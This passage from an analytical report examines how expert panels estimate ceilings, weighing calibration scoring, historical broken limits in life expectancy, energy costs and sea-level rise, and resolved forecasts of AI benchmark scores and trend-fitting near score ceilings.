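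There is also some evidence that skill doesn't carry over between tasks. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other. An expert who splits a compute limit into factors needs both skills.

Benchmark scores cause a technical problem because they have a maximum. Hanea and Nane report that experts who estimate very high percentages sometimes put their 95th percentile at 100%, and that analysts then usually subtract a tiny amount, such as 10⁻⁸, to keep the formulas working. They also say that an analyst can safely fix the interval for percentages at 0 to 100. Doing both distorts the weights. An expert who gives 60%, 80% and 95% has an information score of 0.74. If she gives 60%, 80% and 100% instead, and the analyst subtracts 10⁻⁸ of a percentage point, her score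 rises to 1.61, because she now appears to have put 5% of her probability into a tiny interval. Her weight could more than double even though her range has become wider. The true value will also practically never exceed her 95th percentile, so that estimate can't be shown to be too low. The analyst should return such an answer and ask what score the expert thinks has a one-in-twenty chance of being exceeded.

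The accuracy test also assumes that the questions are independent. If a single shock to chip supply moves all ten answers, the analyst has closer to one observation than ten. Spreading the questions over different suppliers, countries and years would help, as would including some that already have answers the experts are unlikely to know.

For feasible limits, then, it makes more sense to use calibration questions for screening than for fine weighting. A score as low as C's 0.002 is a good reason to distrust an expert's range on any question, unless one shared shock explains her misses. The difference between 0.83 and 0.39 doesn't justify letting one expert's upper tail replace another's, so the analyst can weight everyone who passes equally. The analyst should also publish a version of the pool that includes the excluded experts, so readers can see whether the screening removed the only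 people who thought a very large run was possible.

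## Claimed limits in other fields and what became of them

Calibration questions mostly test experts on ordinary values. Evidence of how well experts estimate limits has to come from fields where people stated a maximum, or the upper end of a range, and others later compared it with what happened. In the best-known cases, the experts set the limit too low. These cases are a useful warning, but the record is one-sided because limits set too high are rarely detected.

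### Life expectancy

In 1928, when life expectancy in the United States was about 57 years, the American statistician Louis Dublin claimed that average life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. But according to Life Extension Magazine, some people in New Zealand already had a life expectancy of 65.93 years. The magazine also describes a 1990 claim that people who reach 50 could not live beyond 85 on average, a limit that Japanese women exceeded in 1996.

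Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, argue that experts have repeatedly announced ceilings on life expectancy that turned out to be wrong. Our World in Data, which has redrawn their chart, reports that some population passed the claimed maximum within five years of publication, on average. The claims came from individual authors and institutions, not from structured panels, and a maximum stated without a probability can't be scored for calibration.

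Oeppen and Vaupel compare claimed limits on life expectancy with the record, which is the highest national life expectancy at the time. The record rose by about a quarter of a year per year for 160 years, starting from just over 45 years among Swedish women in 1840. At that pace, a limit that was broken after five years was only about 1.25 years above the record when it was published. Setting a limit that close to the record looks a lot like anchoring. Dublin's mistake was more basic, and a panel could have avoided it by looking up the highest life expectancy in any country before naming a maximum.

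Researchers still disagree about whether life expectancy has reached a limit. *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, by Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues, lists Olshansky and his co-authors among those who think it has, and Oeppen and Vaupel among those who don't. Gains have appeared to slow in some countries, which Oeppen and Vaupel attribute to laggards catching up and leaders falling behind, since a country that is catching up gains quickly and then slows to the pace at which the record life expectancy rises. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says* objected that Oeppen and Vaupel were "completely ignoring the biology".

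A 2016 study in *Nature* argued that human life spans have already begun to level off, as Henry reports in *Study: Human Life Span Maxed Out*. The study also found that average life expectancy was still rising. People who disagree about whether life span has a limit are therefore partly discussing different ceilings, one on the average and one on the maximum, because many more people can live to 90 without anyone breaking the record for the oldest person.

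The straight line doesn't settle the dispute either, because a steady rise shows only that no ceiling has slowed progress yet. The line would put record life expectancy at about 85 in 2000 and 100 in 2060. If gains slow well before 2060, people who extended the line will have forecast too high, the opposite of Dublin's error.

### Energy technology costs

Estimating how low a cost could fall is similar to estimating a capability ceiling. An expert who gives a 5th percentile for the future cost of solar panels is estimating how far progress could plausibly go.

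Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared elicited forecasts for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. They also produced forecasts from two simple models, starting from various past years. One was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other was Moore's law, which they use to mean that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

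The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were also closer. But both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, a change that past trends did not reflect and the experts had not allowed for. In the forecasts for 2030, which covered ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

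CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that it covers one period and a group of correlated technologies. Its six technologies therefore provide fewer than six independent tests. A single wave of subsidies, for example, could have pushed several costs below the experts' ranges at once. The comparison also requires an observed 2019 cost, so it probably leaves out technologies that stalled before anyone built them.

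*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) says that retrospective reviews find many expert forecasts of technology seriously overconfident. Wind power is one example. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* describes a 2020 survey in which experts' predicted costs for 2050 were half those in a 2015 survey. Costs had fallen in the five years between the surveys, which led experts to lower their forecasts.

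Experts may be cautious partly because they fear ridicule. Gambhir, a researcher interviewed by Quartz, said they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar power has done it. If he is right, anonymous estimates should help, at least until the organiser shows everyone the group's median. Gambhir also thought that costs might still reach a floor. Solar prices had risen slightly in early 2021, when polysilicon became expensive.

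Asking experts a different question may improve forecasts more than choosing different experts. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much each needs customising, rather than what the technology would cost. They then used the answers to choose a rate for Wright's law from the record of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The history of these technologies is well known, so hindsight could have influenced the ratings. But the approach is sensible, since an engineer can examine a component to judge its complexity but would have to predict its price in 2040.

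A panel on compute could likewise start from the trend in chip output or cost and ask the experts what would make that trend speed up or stop.

### Sea-level rise from ice sheets

Forecasts of ice-sheet loss are the closest parallel to forecasts of AI ceilings, because planners need the upper tail and nobody can check it yet. For *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013), Bamber and Aspinall surveyed 14 experts in 2010 and 13 of them again in 2012. They weighted the experts with the classical model, using only four calibration questions. The panel's median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise between 2010 and 2100 was 29 cm, and its 95th percentile was 84 cm.

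Bamber and Aspinall calculated the 84 cm from the experts' estimates of how fast each ice sheet would be adding to sea level in 2100. The combined 95th percentile was 17.6 mm a year, and the calculation assumed that the rate would climb to that in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year. If it instead reached 17.6 mm by 2055 and stayed there, the total would be about 120 cm. Bamber and Aspinall also chose the correlations between the ice sheets, and found that these choices had some effect on the upper tail but very little on the median.

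Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) report a larger exercise in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. In 2018 they brought 22 experts to two-day workshops in Washington and near London, and asked 16 calibration questions. The experts discussed the questions and then answered privately. The next day they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers, but few did. The table gives the closest comparison Bamber and colleagues could make between the two studies.

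| Panel | Warming by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.5 °C, the experts' own forecast | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2018 | 2 °C | 18 cm | 73 cm |
| 2018 | 5 °C | 43 cm | 170 cm |

(The published 2018 figures are about 8 cm higher because they add the ice loss already under way.) Halfway between the two 2018 scenarios, the 95th percentile would be about 120 cm, roughly 45% above the earlier panel's, while the median would be almost the same. This comparison is rough because the questions and periods differed.

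The 2018 experts had probably read new research on how Antarctica responded to past warm periods and on marine ice cliff instability, in which tall cliffs at the edge of an ice sheet collapse under their own weight. Most of them had also come to think that Greenland's recent ice loss was caused by outside factors such as warming rather than natural variation. Bamber and colleagues are cautious about the explanation, and a change of experts could account for some of the shift. But between the first two surveys, which mostly involved the same people, the upper limit for West Antarctica had already risen from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year, while the central estimate stayed almost the same.

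They call this negative learning, meaning that the range widens as experts understand the problem better. Ranges from panels on AI ceilings may also widen this way, for example when someone discovers a new way to spread training over many sites. An organiser who expects each new panel to give a narrower range would then mistake the wider one for a step backwards.

#### Whose tail, and which extremes go together

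The choice of experts can change the 95th percentile more than new science does. Before the workshops, the organisers sent the experts an example from an earlier nine-person trial that assumed 3 °C of warming. With equal weights, the 95th percentile was 112 cm. Performance weights left only two experts and cut it to 72 cm. In 2018 the optimal cut-off would again have left two experts, so Bamber and colleagues chose a looser one that kept eight.

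Two of the eight experts forecasting sea-level rise together had over half the weight, as Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) show in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. One of the two expected almost twice as much rise as the other. Across all eight, individual 95th percentiles for the 5 °C scenario ranged from just under 1 m to 2.1 m. All eight had passed the same accuracy test, so the calibration questions can't show whose upper tail is right.

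When experts split a quantity into pieces, they also have to judge how the pieces depend on each other. The 2018 panel did this for ice sheets, which lose mass through meltwater and through ice that flows into the sea. The organisers asked each expert how likely one process was to exceed the expert's 95th percentile for it if another had exceeded its own. If the two are independent, the answer is 5%, but an expert who thinks the same warming drives both extremes might say 50% or 80%. Asking only about ordinary values would miss this, because two processes can be almost unrelated in normal years and still reach extremes together.

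Kurowicka and colleagues recalculated the 5 °C forecast with and without these answers. Treating the processes as independent gave a 95th percentile of 148 cm, and including the dependence raised it to 165 cm. The chance that the ice sheets would add more than 2 m rose from 1% to 4.8%, even though the mean barely changed and the median fell. A compute panel could similarly ask experts how likely power supply is to exceed their 95th percentile for it if chip supply exceeds theirs, since a boom in investment could raise both.

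#### Objections to the ice-sheet forecasts

In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, de Vries and van de Wal criticize the 2013 paper for leaving the experts' strong disagreement largely undiscussed, and they propose a "consensus" distribution instead. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) reply in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* that this amounts to averaging quantiles, which often fails the classical model's accuracy test. They are right about the consensus distribution, but the original criticism is still partly justified, because a linear pool preserves disagreement only among experts who receive weight, and performance weighting often gives most of the panel none.

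The forecast also depends on which probability distribution the analyst chooses. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* compares uniform, beta and normal interpretations of the same judgements about Antarctica and finds that the forecasts differ considerably, especially in the tails.

A summary can also omit the tail of a panel's estimates. For 2200, in the 5 °C scenario, the 2018 panel's 83rd percentile was 2.5 m and its 95th was 7.5 m. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported only a "likely" range in its 2013 assessment, from the 17th to the 83rd percentile. A range like that would leave out the 7.5 m figure.

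The first real check will come in 2050, for which the 2018 panel gave 95th percentiles of 27 and 38 cm. Even then, the single outcome would most likely fall below a 95th percentile whether that percentile was good or far too high.

### Limits that were too high

Suppose the true limit of some quantity is 100, and the record stands at 80 and rises by one a year. Twenty experts each estimate the limit, and their answers are the odd numbers from 81 to 119. Their average is 100, which is exactly right. Ten years later the record has reached five of the estimates, after an average of five years. It will eventually reach only ten of the twenty. Someone who collects only the estimates that the record has reached will conclude that experts always guess too low.

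Famous lists of broken limits leave out the limits that still stand. Oeppen and Vaupel were arguing that no ceiling on life expectancy was in sight, and an average time until a limit fails can include only limits that have failed. A fair count would start with every maximum published before some date, including those that still stand, but even then nobody could tell which of the surviving limits were too high. Dublin's limit was wrong on the day he published it, however the list was selected. Selection also doesn't explain the 160-year rise in record life expectancy, which is the stronger part of Oeppen and Vaupel's case.

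A forecast for a given date can turn out too high or too low, so the energy results are more informative than a list of broken limits. Forecasters have expected too much progress from some technologies, including hydrogen and carbon capture. A panel on AI should therefore forecast the record for a given year as well as the limit itself, because only the forecast of the record can turn out too high.

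None of these cases compares a structured panel with unstructured experts on the same limit, so they can't show that structure makes limits more accurate. The energy experts gave probability ranges and still did worse than simple models. Structure did make the ice-sheet forecast easier to examine. The organisers had recorded each expert's percentiles and answers about extremes, so six years later Kurowicka and colleagues could recalculate the upper tail and show how much the answers about extremes had added to it.

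## Resolved forecasts of AI benchmark scores

Three groups have forecast AI benchmark scores for particular dates, and at least some of their forecasts can now be checked. Participants in a 2022 tournament mostly underestimated progress, as did the typical expert on a panel that began in 2025. Respondents to a public survey about 2025 came much closer, but skill may be only part of the reason.

### The 2022 tournament

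The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives for accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

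By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
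| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark, these figures are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. On that reading, only the Olympiad result was above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and their 90% ranges would have contained the other three. But all four results were higher than the superforecasters expected. If the questions were independent and the superforecasters well calibrated, surprises this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The same calculation gives about 13% for the experts, so their record is compatible with good calibration.

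The four questions weren't independent, though, because the same improvements in language models raised scores on all of them. The tournament therefore tested the two groups on something closer to one AI question than four. Progress has continued since then. The systems that won gold in 2025 all failed the hardest problem, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, but several systems got all 42 points in July 2026.

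The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes and superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Raising every forecast of technological progress would have made these errors worse.

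The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on all six of these questions, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. An organiser who looked only at the AI questions would choose the experts, but they might have done better there only because AI happened to be a field where optimists did well.

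#### Simple rules as rivals

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one predicting that a quantity will stay the same and the other extending its current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who does better than five out of six participants. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

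This resembles the finding of Meng and colleagues that simple models forecast energy costs better than experts did. However, the institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither is true of benchmark scores since 2022, so the overall result is weak evidence that extending a trend would have forecast MATH or MMLU well.

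Short-run accuracy also doesn't yet help to settle disagreements about the long run. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. These correlations show only that accurate forecasters didn't lean towards higher or lower risks, so those forecasters could still turn out to be better at long-run questions.

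### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to forecast scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress and maintains one of the five benchmarks, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents were self-selected, and most were fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

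While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The organisers updated the scores they showed respondents several weeks after the original release.

| Benchmark | Best score at first | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
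| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change from the post-o3 scores would have been off by about 30. The median beat the no-change forecast on each of the five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified.

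The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI read the few dozen written rationales and suggests two causes. Some forecasters noted the difficulty of the tasks but didn't extrapolate the trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. The second group had to forecast both what models could do and what companies would disclose, which an organiser could have asked about separately.

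The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Some respondents argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve, and forecast a score near 90%, where they expected saturation. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, so these respondents may have been roughly right about the effective ceiling but wrong about when scores would reach it.

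Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found a similar error in their own work. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Across all their quantitative measures, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, then later revised this to about 75%. The first estimate averaged over categories, and averaging over individual predictions instead also gives 75%.

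#### Forecasts above the maximum

RE-Bench is the survey's best example of a question whose ceiling isn't obvious. It has seven tasks, such as making code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching a reference solution by human experts. A model can score above 1, but each task has a maximum. The maximums implied by the survey's background notes range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82.

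Some respondents forecast more than 1.82, the estimated effective maximum. They may have disagreed with that estimate, but Epoch AI suspects from their rationales that they hadn't considered it, even though it was on the survey page. A better form would show the estimate beside the answer box and ask anyone whose forecast exceeds it to explain why.

Even this ceiling changed before the question resolved, because the score of 1.13 came from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. The highest possible average on those five was between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two tasks the testers omitted.

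#### Some luck with FrontierMath

The median FrontierMath forecast was within a point of the outcome, but it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. Epoch AI puts the median before o3 at about 30% below the final score, and the median after o3 at about 10% above it. People who forecast after o3 overreacted to a sudden jump in scores.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus, which carried the same question, overreacted more. In an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasters was 65.7%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%. The outcome was well below that. A later estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%, but the question stayed open until the end of December, so they may have seen results as they came in.

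The starting scores were also imperfect. The 24% starting score after o3 came from OpenAI's own tests, but the outcome was determined by Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score had been 18.7%. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents' forecasts were partly based on problems that were no longer in the test.

### How often the ranges held

Respondents could add an 80% range (10th to 90th percentile) to each forecast, but fewer than 40% gave a usable one. The figures below come from Epoch AI, which later corrected the OSWorld outcome. Its figure for that benchmark may not reflect the correction.

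| Question | Usable ranges | Contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome (557 of 684), almost exactly the share expected. These ranges were far better calibrated than the 90% ranges studied by McKenzie and colleagues, which contained the outcome 39% to 41% of the time.

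This evidence is weaker than the number of ranges suggests. The survey tested its respondents on only five benchmark results, and all 130 Cybench ranges were scored against the same one. One different result could have changed the total considerably. Respondents who gave a range may also have been more careful than those who didn't.

The upper ends of the ranges look worse than the average. A calibrated forecaster's 90th percentile should be too low one time in ten. On Cybench, 30% of the ranges missed the true score, and most of those probably ended below it, since the median forecast was 20 points too low. If so, the true score exceeded the upper ends up to three times as often as it should have.

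The forecast ranges did worst on revenue, the only quantity without a maximum. The median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised revenue was $16 billion, but actual revenue reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure caused some, but not most, of the error. Epoch AI calculates that with the right starting figure, even a growth rate at the top of the range many respondents used would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

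### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The institute says 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the same questions.

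Only about 7% of the experts on the main sampling lists completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues therefore weight the answers so that the panel matches its original target group in age, experience, education and several other respects. These weights hardly change the results and, unlike those in the classical model, aren't based on how accurate each expert is.

Panellists see background information and past values before they answer. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90. Panellists' rewards depend on a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one example.

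For most quantities, LEAP asks for the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) explains that the analysts fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine samples from all the curves. This works like a linear pool, so disagreement between panellists widens the combined distribution. Quantile averaging would have removed the variation due to disagreement between experts, which Murphy and colleagues estimate at 51% of the total variation in forecasts. They attribute the other 49% to the uncertainty that individual experts express.

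Because LEAP collects only quartiles, the upper tail depends on the curve the analysts choose, as with O'Hagan's method. The institute uses distributions such as the beta, which can be capped at 100%, and the gamma, which has no maximum. Neither includes an effective ceiling below 100% unless someone adds one.

#### FrontierMath

In the first LEAP surveys, in 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. If he is right, AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

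Todd is a LEAP panellist reviewing his own record and other people's, so this isn't an independent evaluation. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, which was already too low by the end of 2025. FrontierMath's maintainers published a corrected set of problems in June 2026, so the 40% and the 94% may not refer to the same problems and answers. The size of the experts' error is uncertain because some of the increase could come from corrections to the answer key, which would have raised the effective ceiling.

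A reader who sees only the median would also miss a large minority of the experts. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, and nothing that has happened since contradicts their forecast.

#### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming contest problems. Its organisers keep adding new problems so that models can't have memorised the answers. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that when they introduced the benchmark in 2025, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without external tools.

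LEAP asked about the hard problems between 20 November and 20 December 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% when the institute published those forecasts. Todd says the best score reached 53% by the end of 2025.

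The two figures could both be right. A reader commented on the institute's article that the set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33%. Eight out of 15 would be 53%, so a later run or another model might have reached that score. But 53% is also the old score on the medium problems, and Todd may have taken the wrong number. The safer figure is 33%, because the institute runs the forecasting question and gives 33% as the lowest value at which the question can resolve. Either number is far above the median for 2026.

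A set of 15 problems is also very small. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average has about a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15, and a model that solves 14% has about a 5% chance. The organisers update the problems and the question counts the best score on any version, so a lucky run or an easy set can raise the final result, but a bad one can't lower it. The experts probably underestimated the models, but by less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

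#### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. When a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

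On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast and came close to the other two medians. Todd had forecast 6 hours. The question will resolve at the end of the year, so the size of the forecasts' errors is not yet known.

The experts' answers also imply an oddly sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030, which means doubling only every 29 to 39 months after December. The two medians may have come from different people, so perhaps no individual held both views. Still, if the organisers had shown panellists the growth rate implied by their answers, some would probably have changed an answer or explained why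 they expected growth to slow so much.

#### A question about unsolved mathematics

LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven famous problems. In *Wave 2*, the experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the problems. Todd says formally validating it could take several years.

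One such event wouldn't show that 10% was a bad forecast. Many sceptical panellists gave low estimates because mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Using a base rate like this is normally good practice, and calibration courses teach it, but this one came entirely from a period when people worked without capable AI. Some sceptics also cited the rule that the prize can't be awarded until two years after publication, although the question was about solving a problem, not winning the money.

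### Experts against superforecasters

In the early LEAP surveys, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in 69% of cases. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. Forecasts also varied little between types of expert. Of 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, slightly more than the roughly 20 expected by chance.

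Superforecasters may be becoming less cautious. In the spring 2026 survey, they expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's overall importance more than the experts had.

The evidence gives no strong reason to fill a panel with only experts or only superforecasters. Experts did better on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but the outcomes of those questions were correlated. Superforecasters have not yet shown that their skill in forecasting politics gives them an advantage on benchmark scores. A mixed panel is the sensible choice, as long as the organiser publishes each group's distributions separately.

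### Which trend to extend

Extending a trend takes judgment, because someone has to choose the scale and the starting date. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 10% in a year. After another four years, adding five points a year gives 30%, doubling every year gives an impossible 160%, and extending the trend in log-odds gives 69%.

Todd attributes some of his errors to not having appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so his forecasts were too low.

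A trend fitted in log-odds stays below the scale maximum but doesn't account for faulty questions. If the benchmark's effective ceiling is 90%, an analyst should divide the scores by 0.9 before fitting the trend. In the example, this gives about 65% after four years instead of 69%. The difference grows as scores approach the ceiling, and the uncorrected trend eventually passes 90%. An organiser could give panellists several trend forecasts, with their assumptions, and ask which assumptions they would change. That would at least separate disagreements about the pace of progress from disagreements about the ceiling.

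### Why the AI Digest forecasts came closer

The AI Digest survey covered only about a year, while the tournament's AI questions covered up to about three years and LEAP's FrontierMath question about five. Errors in an assumed growth rate accumulate over time, so the shorter period gave the survey a clear advantage. But LEAP's questions about LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon also covered roughly a year or less, and the experts' medians still looked low almost immediately.

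The update after o3 also helped. On FrontierMath, it raised the starting score from 2% to 24%, more than half of the eventual rise to 40.7%, so people who answered afterwards had much less left to forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, it accounted for almost two-thirds of the rise. The organisers had no comparable news to add for Cybench or OSWorld, where the median forecasts were 20 and 13 points too low, respectively. On RE-Bench, however, the median forecast was almost exactly right even though the starting score had barely changed.

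The respondents also differed from LEAP's experts in how closely they followed AI and how fast they expected it to progress. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A group with such expectations will tend to forecast well in a year of rapid progress and might have done badly in a slow one. But Epoch AI found that the half who expected such machines scored no better on the benchmark questions than the other half. Optimism alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and close attention to recent scores may have mattered more.

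Part of the difference comes from which questions people can score so far. AI Digest's benchmark questions all resolved at the end of 2025, with one forecast clearly too high, two too low and two nearly exact. LEAP's questions ask for the best score by a future date, so a forecast can be proved too low before that date but not too high. Lists of broken limits on life expectancy have the same bias. LEAP's questions for the end of 2026 will allow a fairer comparison, provided the institute scores all of them, including any on which AI scored below the forecast.

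## Audits and curve fits: where a benchmark's ceiling lies

Anyone who extends a trend in benchmark scores has to decide where the scores will level off, and early scores barely help. Checking the benchmark's problems helps more, but audits of the same benchmark have produced quite different effective ceilings.

### Two curves through the same early scores

Suppose the best score on a new benchmark is 2% at the first reading and 4% at the second. An analyst fits two logistic (S-shaped) curves to these scores, one with a ceiling L of 60% and one with 100%. On a logistic curve, the ratio S / (L − S), where S is the score, grows by the same factor from each reading to the next. With a ceiling of 60%, the ratio goes from 2/58 to 4/56, a factor of 2.07. With a ceiling of 100%, it goes from 2/98 to 4/96, a factor of 2.04. Multiplying each ratio by its factor again for every later reading gives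 the scores that each curve predicts.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 60% | 2% | 4% | 7.7% | 23% | 44% | 55% |
| Ceiling of 100% | 2% | 4% | 7.8% | 26% | 60% | 86% |

The curves differ by a tenth of a point at the third reading and by 31 points at the ninth. On a benchmark of 300 problems, a score of 8% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so nobody could tell the third readings of 7.7% and 7.8% apart. Distinguishing them would take about 250,000 problems. With 300 problems, the curves don't clearly separate until the sixth reading, when they give 34% and 42%. By then the lower curve is more than halfway to its ceiling.

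### Why 2% to 4% is a big step

When the ceiling L is 100%, the ratio of the score S to the remaining gap, S / (L − S), is the odds of solving a problem, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds. A logistic curve with that ceiling is a straight line when plotted as log-odds against time, so equal steps in log-odds take equal amounts of time.

A rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% slightly more than doubles the odds and adds 0.71 to the log-odds. The same increase in log-odds would take a system from 50% to 67%, or from 96% to 98%. A rise from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08. A panellist who thinks of the rise from 2% to 4% as "two points" will badly underestimate how fast scores are rising.

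The ceiling has little effect on this calculation at low scores but a large effect at high ones. A rise from 90% to 92% adds 0.25 if the ceiling is 100%. If the effective ceiling is 94%, the same rise adds 0.72 because it halves the remaining gap.

### Fitted ceilings that later scores broke

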